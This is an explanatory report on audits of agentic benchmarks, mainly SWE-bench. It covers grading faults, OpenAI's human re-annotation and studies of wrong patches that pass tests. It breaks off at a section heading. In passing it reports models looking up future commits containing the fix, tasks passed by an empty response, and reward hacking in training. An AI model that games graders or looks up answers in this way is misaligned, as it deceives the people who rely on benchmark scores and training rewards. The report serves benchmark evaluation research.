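# Audits of Public Agentic Benchmarks: Invalid and Exploitable Tasks

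## How agentic benchmarks are graded, and how a task can be invalid or exploitable

An agentic benchmark is a public set of tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps in a software environment, with an automatic check at the end of each task. The system might have to fix a bug in a program, change a customer's airline booking or find a product on a shopping site. AI companies and outside researchers run these benchmarks to compare models and track progress. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that the check counted as done.

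Older benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams, were easy to grade because a program could compare each answer with a key. Grading an agent (an AI model that can use tools and act on the results) is harder because its output may be an edited codebase, a changed database or a paragraph of prose. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, sort the usual grading methods by the kind of outcome. Benchmark designers run tests on code, compare the final state of the environment with the expected state, search a text answer for the right string, or use a second language model as a judge. Any of these methods can return the wrong verdict, and since 2024 several groups have audited popular benchmarks for tasks where that happens.

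### The parts of a task

Every agentic task has a prompt, which tells the agent what to do, and an environment, which is the software the agent acts on, such as files, tools, websites or an operating system. A grader decides whether the agent did the task. Many benchmarks also supply a reference solution, an answer that passes. The harness is the code that all the tasks in a benchmark share; it sets up each environment, runs the agent and calls the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes this evaluation harness from the "agent harness", the program that lets a model call tools. The agent harness is part of the system under test, so a fault in it is not a fault in the benchmark.

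SWE-bench, the benchmark that auditors have studied most closely, is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Users of a project report bugs or request features there by opening an "issue". A programmer who has a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the maintainers merge it if they approve. Careful programmers also include tests, which are short programs that call the code and check what it returns.

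For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, and had 2,294 tasks left after running the code for each. A script split each pull request into two patches by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch, which is SWE-bench's reference solution.

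The prompt is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The environment is the repository as it stood just before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. The agent has to produce a patch, which is a list of line edits. The average gold patch edits only about 33 lines.

To identify the relevant tests, Jimenez and colleagues ran the pull request's test files without the gold patch and then with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which serve as a proxy for whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times are the PASS_TO_PASS tests, which check that the fix doesn't break something else. A typical task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. The agent does not see these tests.

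To grade a patch, the harness resets the repository to the old version, installs it, adds the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. If the agent's patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the task scores zero. Otherwise, every test on the two lists must pass, and a missing test counts as a failure. Jimenez and colleagues report partial successes separately in an appendix, such as patches that fix the issue but break an old feature, but the headline score counts them as failures. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the same rule, giving a partial fix no more credit than an attempt that produced no valid patch. One unreasonable test among fifty is therefore enough to fail a good patch.

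SWE-bench's prompts are issues that users wrote to report problems, often to people who already knew the code, and its tests are ones that programmers wrote to protect one particular fix. Neither was written to evaluate an AI, and this led to many of the flaws auditors later found in SWE-bench.

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, because an answer that passes proves that the task is solvable and that the grader works. Every gold patch (reference solution) in SWE-bench passed during construction, and anyone can repeat the check with a setting in the harness. But this check only shows that one correct answer passes, not whether other correct answers pass or wrong ones fail.

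### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection happens when the grader marks correct work as wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The programmer who handled the issue decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose wording names versions 0.22 and 0.24 of the library. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the wording comes from a pull request discussion that the agent cannot read. An agent that reasonably responded to the issue by making `copy` work would fail.

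Auditors can classify this fault as an underspecified task or an overly strict test, because the test requires an implementation detail that the prompt omits and nobody could reasonably infer. Either adding the detail to the prompt or loosening the test would fix it, so two audits may list similar tasks under different headings.

Function names cause the same problem. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduced, because even a human developer could not guess the name. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a pipeline for building SWE-bench-style tasks automatically, describes such a task from a Python library called attrs. The tests import a function named `to_bool`, which the original fix added. If a correct fix uses any other name, the test file crashes when it loads.

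Environments can also cause false rejections. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that some SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains that the harness flags failures that probably come from the infrastructure but leaves them in the total, so they still lower the score.

A false acceptance occurs when the grader marks wrong or missing work as correct. In SWE-bench, the usual cause is a low-coverage test, one that checks too little. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which may not cover everything a different patch could affect. In the paper's example from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, an agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests but did not raise an error on another input, where the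 gold patch correctly did.

Overly strict tests lower an agent's score and low-coverage tests raise it, by amounts that depend on the agent. Suppose two agents attempt an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. Ten tasks have overly strict tests that reject every correct solution except the reference one, ten have low-coverage tests that accept anything, and 80 are sound. Neither agent reproduces a reference solution.

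| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 50 | 90 |
| Correct solutions that the grader rejects | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong solutions that the grader accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Reported score | 48 | 82 |

The reported score is the number of correct solutions, minus the false rejections, plus the false acceptances. For the weaker agent, these errors nearly cancel, so ten wrong verdicts change the score by only two points. The stronger agent loses eight points because it produces more correct solutions that strict tests can reject and fewer wrong ones that lax tests can accept. The gap between the agents therefore shrinks from 40 points to 34. A perfect agent would score 90, and the benchmark could not measure any improvement beyond that.

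The share of tasks that an audit counts as flawed, its flaw frequency, does not translate into a fixed error in scores, because the error also depends on the agent being tested. If 20% of the tasks are flawed, a score is not necessarily off by 20 points. For example, an agent that saw the original pull requests during training (a problem called contamination) might pass some of the overly strict tests from memory. OpenAI already thought in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen SWE-bench's tasks.

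Grading requires someone to say what correct work is, which is usually easy but sometimes open to dispute. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to the customer's advantage. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic thinks the model's solution was better than the expected one, but someone who cares about the intent of the airline's rules might agree with the grader. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict, and tasks like this one would probably not meet it.

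### Invalid tasks and exploitable tasks

Auditors mostly count faulty tasks rather than incorrect grades. A task is invalid if a fault in its prompt, environment or grader prevents its score from showing whether the agent has the intended ability. A task is exploitable if an agent can pass it by using a weakness in the grader or environment instead of doing the work. Many tasks are both, but neither property implies the other.

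The scikit-learn task is invalid but hardly exploitable, because its test is so specific that no lazy shortcut passes it. A bug-fixing task can have a clear issue and fair tests and still be exploitable if the copy of the repository includes the project's later history, with the fix. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the AI industry for the research institute Epoch AI, report that models have looked up future commits (later saved versions of the code) in this way. The grade on such a task is wrong only for an agent that looks up the fix.

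τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contains tasks with both faults. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent ought to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent which returns an empty response passes these tasks. The grade cannot tell an agent that understood the ticket rules from one that did nothing, and an agent that wants points without effort can collect them. In their vocabulary this is a failure of task validity (success should require the intended ability) and not of outcome validity (the grade should reflect success).

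A task is exploitable if an agent could cheat on it, even if none has. An auditor can show that the weakness exists by writing an exploit by hand, but showing that ordinary models use it takes separate evidence, normally records of real runs. NIST, the US government's standards agency, writes that researchers have long known AI systems to find and exploit loopholes in their tasks. A benchmark with many exploitable tasks may still rank agents quite fairly if they don't cheat, but one with many invalid tasks gives misleading grades even to agents that never try to.

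### Faults in one task and faults in the harness

A task-level flaw, such as the scikit-learn warning, affects one task. A harness-level flaw lies in shared code and affects nearly every task. In SWE-bench, a harness flaw can also affect only the tasks from one repository. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers of software images: a base with the language and its tools, a layer of dependencies for each repository, and a layer for each task. Jimenez and colleagues also wrote separate programs to read the test logs of different repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, so a mistake in the program that reads Django's logs could corrupt the grading of up to 37% of the tasks.

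The evaluation guide warns that the harness stores each verdict by run name and task name. If a user submits a new patch under an old run name, the harness returns the old verdict without testing the patch. The designers intended this to avoid repeating work, but anyone who missed the warning could report a wrong score for the whole benchmark.

The percentage of flawed tasks in an audit can be a poor guide to how much work the repairs will take. One hole in a harness can make nearly every task exploitable, and changing a few lines of code may fix them all. Overly strict tests in a tenth of the tasks take much longer to fix, because someone has to go through those tasks one at a time.

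### The grader's verdict as a training reward

AI companies also use tasks of this kind to train models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like benchmark tasks, these training tasks have a prompt, an environment and a grader. Barber and Denain's first example is a repository with a bug and a test suite, much like a SWE-bench task. One employee of a startup that builds such environments told them that requests for training exceed requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times.

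A grading error makes a benchmark score less accurate, but in training it produces a wrong reward, and the effect depends on whether the grader wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts an attempt. Some algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If the grader rejects every attempt, the algorithm has nothing to compare, and the developer has wasted computing time. If the grader rejects most attempts but accepts one that got past it by a trick, the algorithm reinforces the trick. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model obtains a high score or reward without doing what the task was meant to measure. It can be hard to spot from the pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and a task solved only by an occasional exploit would meet that criterion as well as a hard, valid one. Developers rarely publish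 their training environments, so public benchmarks are the closest thing outsiders can inspect.

The audits began with SWE-bench. OpenAI published its re-examination of the benchmark in August 2024, and that work produced the subset SWE-bench Verified. In 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (March) and *UTBoost* (June) both examined wrong patches that pass the tests. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of Zhu and colleagues followed in July 2025 and covered ten benchmarks. OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and audited a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, that July. BenchJack looks for ways to score on ten benchmarks without solving their tasks, and Auto Benchmark Audit runs automated checks on 168 benchmarks.

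## OpenAI's 2024 human re-annotation of SWE-bench

OpenAI's interest in SWE-bench came from its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities. In 2024, the ability to do software engineering without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. If SWE-bench contained tasks that no model could pass, a model would look less capable than it was, and OpenAI could miss the point at which it reached that level.

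OpenAI tested the benchmark and found three kinds of fault: overly strict or irrelevant tests, underspecified issues, and environments so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent wrote. OpenAI and the SWE-bench authors addressed the environment problem by building a new harness that runs each task in a container, an isolated package with the right versions of all the software. For the other two faults, people had to read the tasks one at a time.

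### How the annotators worked

OpenAI drew a random sample of 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and asked 93 software developers with Python experience to review them. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks as carefully as they could, and every candidate had to pass onboarding tests based on those 50. The developers did not need to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with each codebase. Each task got separate labels from three developers, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, or 55 per developer. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper about automating this kind of review, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours.

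OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain two main questions. The first is whether the issue text is clear enough for an experienced engineer to make a meaningful attempt, with access to the code but no chance to ask for clarification. Annotators had to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, because an agent would not see them. The second is whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests. Annotators answered both on a scale from 0 to 3, roughly as follows.

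| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a successful solution requires | Accept every correct solution |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague; unclear what success would look like | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

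OpenAI treated ratings of 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as severe. Annotators had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take, could report any other major problem, and rated their confidence in their answers.

For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. A 2 from any annotator on either question was enough to remove a task, as was one report of another major problem. OpenAI reasoned that faults can be ambiguous and easy for reviewers to miss, so it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

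The instructions, however, asked annotators to open the original pull request before starting, so many of them probably knew the fix when they judged whether the issue was clear without it. This could have made vague issues look clearer to them than they would to an agent.

### The scikit-learn task

OpenAI's main example of a bad task is the scikit-learn task. The issue concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, which converts documents into tables of word weights. The issue's text contains little more than a title, two links to places in the source code and the user's question about whether they were missing something. An agent could find the code because the links include the file name and line numbers, but it would then have to decide whether ignoring the `copy` setting was a bug or intended behaviour.

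A competent developer could reasonably respond in at least four ways:

- make the setting work;
- delete it;
- explain in the documentation that it does nothing;
- keep it for now and warn users that it will go away.

The hidden test creates a vectorizer, fits it to sample documents and uses it with `copy=True`. The test passes only if that last step produces a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is due to be removed) with the message from the original fix.

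The first three responses fail because they produce no such warning. The fourth produces the right kind of warning but still fails unless its wording matches. An agent might be able to work out the version numbers in the message from the repository, but not the rest of the sentence. The annotator instructions use this task as their example of severity 2 for the issue and severity 3 for the tests.

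OpenAI contrasts it with a task from SymPy. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that `kernS` now handles that expression. An annotator rated both the issue and the test 0.

Other tasks fall between the two. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) discusses a Django task whose issue asks the developer to deprecate the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. That request is clear, so an agent would know to add a warning. But the test again passes only if the warning uses the exact wording that the original programmer chose, and the annotators judged the test inadequate. Clarifying the issue would help only if someone pasted the message into it.

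### What the annotators flagged

At least one annotator rated the issue text severely underspecified in 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks, and at least one judged that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI removed the tasks with these or other major problems, which made up 68.3% of the sample and left about 539 tasks.

The two kinds of flag overlapped heavily. The percentages of tasks flagged for issues and for tests add up to 99.4, but removals totaled 68.3%, so at least 31% of the tasks had both flags. At least four in five of the tasks with an unclear issue therefore also had tests that at least one annotator considered unfair. One would expect this overlap from tasks like the scikit-learn one, where the same missing detail makes the issue vague and the test strict. The test question accounted for most of the removals, since the issue question and the free-form reports together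 removed only another 7.2% of the sample.

Many tasks also had clear issues but unfair tests. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found 112 tasks in OpenAI's released labels where all three annotators faulted the tests, rated the issue clear and reported nothing else wrong. They asked two language models to judge the tests from the issue and the test code alone. Both models found the tests too strict in 65 of the 67 such tasks that they had not used to develop their prompt. The same pair flagged only 4 of 94 tasks that annotators and agents had both treated as fine. The annotators' verdict therefore seems fairly reliable where they were unanimous.

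### What the worst-of-three rule does to the numbers

The 68.3% figure is the share of SWE-bench tasks that at least one of OpenAI's three annotators per task objected to, not the share that are broken. It depends on the number of annotators, since adding more could only raise it or leave it unchanged.

The 68.3% alone is little guide to how often a typical annotator flagged a task. The average annotator would have flagged 68.3% of tasks if all three had always agreed, but only a third of that, 22.8%, if no two had ever flagged the same task. If they had flagged tasks independently at a common rate *p*, the chance that all three would pass a task would be (1 − *p*)³. Setting this equal to the 31.7% that survived gives a *p* of about 32%.

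OpenAI released the individual labels. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used them to build a dataset of tasks on which all three annotators agreed, and its counts imply how the rest of the sample divided.

| Tasks out of 1,699 | Tests may reject valid solutions | Issue underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator flagged it | 660 (39%) | 1,049 (62%) |
| One or two flagged it | 718 (42%) | 589 (35%) |
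| All three flagged it | 321 (19%) | 61 (4%) |
| Possible range for the average annotator | 33–47% | 15–27% |

The last row gives a range because it is unclear whether the split tasks had one flag or two. The second and third rows sum to OpenAI's 61.1% and 38.3%, to within a tenth of a point.

Independence is a poor assumption. If annotators had flagged tests independently, at a rate that produced the 61.1%, they would have unanimously flagged the tests in about 2% of tasks, but they did so in 19%. When annotators tend to object to the same tasks, each has to object more often to reach a given total. The average annotator must therefore have flagged at least 33% of tasks for their tests alone, already more than the 32% estimated for all faults together under independence.

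Oliva and colleagues measured agreement between annotators by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for the released labels. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they disagree as often as chance would produce. They reported 0.41 for the tests and, for the issue text, 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on the labels.

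The alpha of 0.41 implies that the average annotator faulted the tests in roughly 39% of tasks. In each of the 718 split tasks, two of the three pairs of annotators disagreed, so about 28% of pairs disagreed across the whole sample. An alpha of 0.41 means that this is 59% of the disagreement expected by chance, which must therefore be about 48%. Two people who each flag tasks at rate *p* disagree by chance 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time, which equals 48% when *p* is about 39%. At that rate, about 330 of the split tasks had two flags and about 390 had one.

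If OpenAI had required at least two of the three annotators to flag a task, it would have removed about 38% of the tasks for their tests instead of 61%. For the issue text, the same calculation suggests that the average annotator flagged 18 or 19% of tasks and that a majority flagged between 11 and 14%, compared with the 38.3% that OpenAI reported. These estimates assume that Oliva and colleagues calculated alpha on the severe-or-minor split they describe. The conclusion that the worst-of-three rule inflated the issue figure more than the test figure doesn't depend on these estimates. Of the 650 tasks flagged for their issue text, 589 had at least one annotator who thought the text was good enough.

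This matters for anyone who uses the labels as ground truth. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a pipeline for collecting new tasks, tested language models against the worst-of-three label for issue clarity. With a prompt adapted from OpenAI's rubric, single models found only 5 to 24% of the issues labeled underspecified, though most of the issues they flagged did have that label. These low rates partly reflect how the label was built, since even a judge who agreed with the majority of annotators on every task would have found only about a third of the issues labeled underspecified.

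Better annotators would probably not have removed the disagreement. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven researchers, each with at least three years of professional software experience, applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from another dataset, SWE-Gym, and met weekly to discuss conflicts. Alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from slightly below zero to 0.39 for the tests over the seven weeks. Alpha for the tests was unusually high in a week when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest when the team reached a project they did not know well. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliar code, and some from the word "reasonable", which the rubric leaves annotators to interpret.

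*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) followed OpenAI's guidelines to build a benchmark in seven other programming languages, with two annotators per task. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 candidates (66%), about twice the share that survived OpenAI's filter. The projects differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the number of annotators and how much from the tasks, but the gap is a reason not to apply OpenAI's 68.3% removal rate to every benchmark built in the SWE-bench style.

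OpenAI recognised most of this at the time. It said its filter was probably "overzealous" and accepted that it would remove good tasks. That was reasonable for building a clean benchmark, since there were plenty of tasks to spare.

The rule does not catch faults that all three annotators missed. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers re-read the tasks that the annotators had unanimously passed. They discarded 148 of the 660 tasks whose tests the annotators had judged fair, mainly because a test required an exact error message that the issue never mentioned. They also discarded 34 of the 1,049 whose issues the annotators had judged clear, mainly because key information was behind a link.

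Their examples show that these judgments are not clear-cut either. One is a Django task in which certain commands crash with a stack trace instead of printing a normal usage error. The test checks for the line "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'" after the command's name. Python's standard argument parser writes that line by itself, so a natural fix would probably produce it without guesswork. The other is a task from the plotting library matplotlib, where the missing information is in embedded images. The annotators followed OpenAI's instruction to assume that the agent could see such images, but the task is unfair to an agent that receives only text.

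### Tests that accept wrong work

Both main questions were about unfairness to good agents. In the section of the instructions on tests, headed "False Negatives", annotators had to judge whether the tests rely on narrow details that would penalise a correct solution. The section has no question about whether a wrong solution could pass.

An annotator who noticed such a weakness could still report it. The questionnaire asked whether there was any other major reason not to use the task, with a yes-or-no answer and a box for an explanation. OpenAI gave an easily gamed test as an example of such a reason. But noticing that a test checks too little takes deliberate effort, because the reviewer has to imagine a plausible wrong fix and check whether the test would reject it. The annotators were not instructed to do that. The free-form reports alone removed at most 7.2% of the sampled tasks, and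 some of that 7.2% was removed because of unclear issue descriptions.

The rubric gives a test the best rating if it "perfectly cover[s] all possible solutions", which means that it accepts every correct one. This wording is easy to misread because programmers normally use "coverage" for how much of the code's behaviour a test checks. That is close to the opposite concern, since a test that checks nothing would accept every solution, correct or wrong. Oliva and colleagues call the rubric's criterion "test coverage", and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* defines test coverage partly in terms of wrong solutions passing, although its labels come from annotators who mostly judged something else. The SWE-bench team describes the remaining tasks as ones whose test patches reviewers checked to be correct, which is a stronger claim than the questionnaire supports.

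The emphasis makes sense because OpenAI worried that SWE-bench understated what models could do. Low-coverage tests do not cause that problem, and the annotation campaign left them largely unexamined.

### SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o's score

OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 539 tasks that passed the filter for SWE-bench Verified. It included as many as it could of the tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

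The filter removed a larger share of the difficult tasks. In the full sample, 77.8% of the tasks had an estimate of less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. If OpenAI kept all the long tasks that passed the filter, as its description implies, those 45 are only about 12% of the longer tasks, while about 37% of the shorter tasks passed. A likely reason is that a bigger change involves more names, messages and design decisions, any of which a test can turn into a requirement. The tasks on which all annotators agreed fit this explanation. After the clean-up in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, their reference solutions average 78 lines where the tests are inadequate and 14 lines where they are adequate.

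To see how the filter affected scores, OpenAI ran GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, with several open-source programs for solving SWE-bench tasks. With the best of them, Agentless, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu report figures suggesting that the 30 best public submissions now solve about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified on average, even though the two judges in their study still consider the tests too strict in 23% of its tasks.

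A doubled score could mean that OpenAI had removed either impossible tasks or difficult ones. To find out which, OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. If the new benchmark had only shifted towards easy tasks, the score within each band would have stayed the same, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers had filtered to be easier. With SWE-bench Verified, the programs' average score also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks.

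This is decent evidence that the filter removed some unfair tasks, but it does not completely separate the two explanations. The bands are wide, with 20-minute and 55-minute tasks in the same band. The annotators also estimated times assuming that someone had already cleared up any ambiguity. The line counts suggest that the removed tasks had larger reference solutions, so they could have been harder than the remaining tasks in the same band. If that is so, scores within the band would have risen even if all the tests had been fair. OpenAI also ran each program only once.

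The scores also give a rough idea of how many of the removed tasks were really impossible. If GPT-4o's 33.2% holds for all the survivors, which made up 31.7% of the sample, they would account for about 10.5 points of its 16% on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points would have come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o would have passed about 8% of them. If all the removed tasks had been impossible, its score on the survivors would have been about 50%.

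The estimate ignores the change of harness and any difference between the sample and the full benchmark. Some of those passes may have come from low-coverage tests or from solutions that GPT-4o had seen in training. Still, GPT-4o solved only a third of the tasks the annotators considered fair, yet it passed one in twelve of those they rejected. This fits OpenAI's own view that the filter removed a good number of usable tasks along with the bad ones.

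## Studies of wrong patches that pass SWE-bench tests

Outside researchers had better material than OpenAI's annotators for finding wrong patches that pass, because most teams on the SWE-bench leaderboard publish the patches their agents wrote. Anyone can check whether the ones that passed really fix the issue. Four academic studies did so between October 2024 and March 2026, and a fifth study asked the projects' own maintainers.

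These studies mostly count patches, whereas OpenAI counted tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable. One low-coverage test can accept wrong patches from thirty agents, while another may accept none because every agent that passed the task happened to fix the bug properly.

### Reading the patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined one agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, which was the best open-source entry on the leaderboard when they began. It was listed as solving 286 of the 2,294 tasks. They kept the 251 patches whose logs showed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference solution, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

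Of the 251 patches, 160 were classified as suspicious. In 82 cases (32.7%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. Another 78 (31.1%) were attributed to weak tests. Of these, 37 patches were incomplete, 32 were incorrect, and nine changed different files or functions from the reference solution.

The 82 leaks are a separate problem from false acceptances. In one SymPy task, the issue includes the exact code change that fixes the bug. An agent that copies it produces a correct patch and should pass, but the pass is weak evidence that the agent can fix bugs. The count may be too high for ordinary use of the benchmark, because Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models receive the comments as well as the issue, while OpenAI describes an agent that sees only the main issue text. The study doesn't separate leaks in the issue from leaks in the comments.

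The weak-test figure depends on the researchers' reading of the code, and at least one of their examples looks mistaken. One Django issue asks for a way to reverse an `OrderedSet`, which stores its items as the keys of a dictionary. The reference solution reverses the dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues conclude that the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as the paper describes them, return the same items in the same order. The nine patches in "different files" are also doubtful examples, since programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

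The paper gives two corrected scores for the agent, 3.97% and 5.49%, compared with 12.47% on the leaderboard. The lower score is based on the 91 patches that the researchers judged correct, out of 2,294 tasks. The higher score comes from subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286, which puts back 35 patches that the researchers had excluded because the logs didn't confirm a pass. With those 35 left out of both counts, the score falls from 10.9% (251 passes) to 4.0% (91). Leaks and weak tests each account for about half of that drop.

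On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent passed 112 tasks, and Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of those patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. The rate is lower than the 31% on the full benchmark but still substantial, as one would expect because the filter used to create Verified targeted unfair tests. They also collected 548 newer tasks without leaked solutions and reported that about 68% of the passing patches there were wrong. The 68% figure is uncertain because, for two of the four systems they tested, the categories in the results don't add up to the stated totals.

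### Running the project's other tests

Running the test files that SWE-bench's harness skips is an easier check that requires no judgment about the code. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the systems CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

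They counted a patch as wrong if some test passed with the reference solution and failed with the patch. To rule out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, they ran each such test 20 more times with the reference solution. They also ignored tests that only check coding conventions, such as having no spaces at the end of a line.

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the full test suites, and the three systems' scores fell by an average of 4.5 points. One Django task was to produce session data in an older format when a particular setting is on. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed another test, apparently because Django's existing decoder for the old format could not read the patch's output.

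The 7.8% figure is probably the most reliable in this literature, because the project's own programmers wrote the extra tests before the fix existed and so could not have tailored them to the reference solution. It is also a minimum, since old tests mostly catch damage to old features and are unlikely to fail when a patch handles only part of a new request.

### Writing new tests

*UTBoost* uses GPT-4o to write the missing tests. Its program gives the model the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. The model picks the files where a new test belongs, then the functions, then the lines, and then writes the test. The program requests 61 versions, nearly all with high randomness so that they differ.

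The program then runs the new tests on two copies of the repository, one with the reference solution and one with the agent's patch, and flags the task if the results differ. Two of the researchers, each with four years of experience in software testing, read the tests and both patches for each flagged task and decide together whether the original tests were inadequate.

One of their examples comes from seaborn, a plotting library. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to points whose coordinates are in columns x and y. The task is to make it handle missing values. The original test removes both x and y from the same rows. A patch by IBM's agent SWE-1.0 drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then have different lengths. The made-up data below illustrate this, with a dash for a missing value.

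| Missing values | x | y | IBM's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same row (original test) | 1, 2, –, 4, 5 | 2, 4, –, 8, 10 | Four values each; correct curve |
| In x only (added test) | 1, 2, –, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Four and five values; error |
| In different rows (neither test) | 1, –, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, –, 10 | Four values each, wrongly paired |

The patched function fails the added test with the message "x and y must have the same number of non-missing values", while the reference solution passes. The third row follows from the patch's code and is arguably worse, because the lengths match and the function would silently fit a curve through points that aren't in the data. Readers can see that the patch is wrong without consulting the reference solution, because the issue asked for a function that copes with missing data and the patched function crashes on ordinary cases of it.

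UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (5.2%) and 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks (7.7%). The two subsets overlap, so these are 36 different tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, and UTBoost's new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. For the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches were wrong.

The 5.2% is a lower bound. The method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the reference solution, and 18% of the Verified tasks had none. It also finds a weak test only if some agent's patch fails on a case the existing tests miss and GPT-4o writes a test for that case. The number of wrong patches found also depends on the agents. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, applied UTBoost's tests to patches by the 30 best agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected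 only 105 of 11,041 passing patches, all from ten tasks.

UTBoost also reports a fault in the code that reads test logs. Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description on the second. SWE-bench's log reader took the description for the name, so one task's list of required tests includes a test called "Regression for #9362". Such errors affected 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, mostly from Django and SymPy. Correcting the log reader exposed only 79 wrong patches that had passed.

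### What the 24% leaderboard figure counts

UTBoost's most quoted result is that it changed 24.4% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. This is the share of agents whose rank changed, 11 of 45, when UTBoost recalculated the scores of agents on the 15 December 2024 leaderboard that had published their patches. The recalculation used both the added tests and the corrected log reader, so the figure does not measure the effect of the weak tests alone. On SWE-bench Lite, 18 of 44 agents (40.9%) changed rank.

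Zhu and colleagues repeat these numbers in an appendix but swap them, giving 40.9% for Verified and 24.4% for Lite.

Because the leaderboard was crowded, losing a few patches could change an agent's rank. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% after losing seven patches, and an agent called devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6% after losing three, so the two now share first place. Two other agents that had been tied at 50.0% fell to 49.4% and 49.2%, a difference of one task. Across all 45 agents, the researchers withdrew 169 passes, an average of fewer than four per agent, which lowered the average score by about 0.75 points. These corrections matter when comparing two agents a point apart, but they hardly affect an estimate of what agents in general can do.

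### Why different behaviour does not prove a patch wrong

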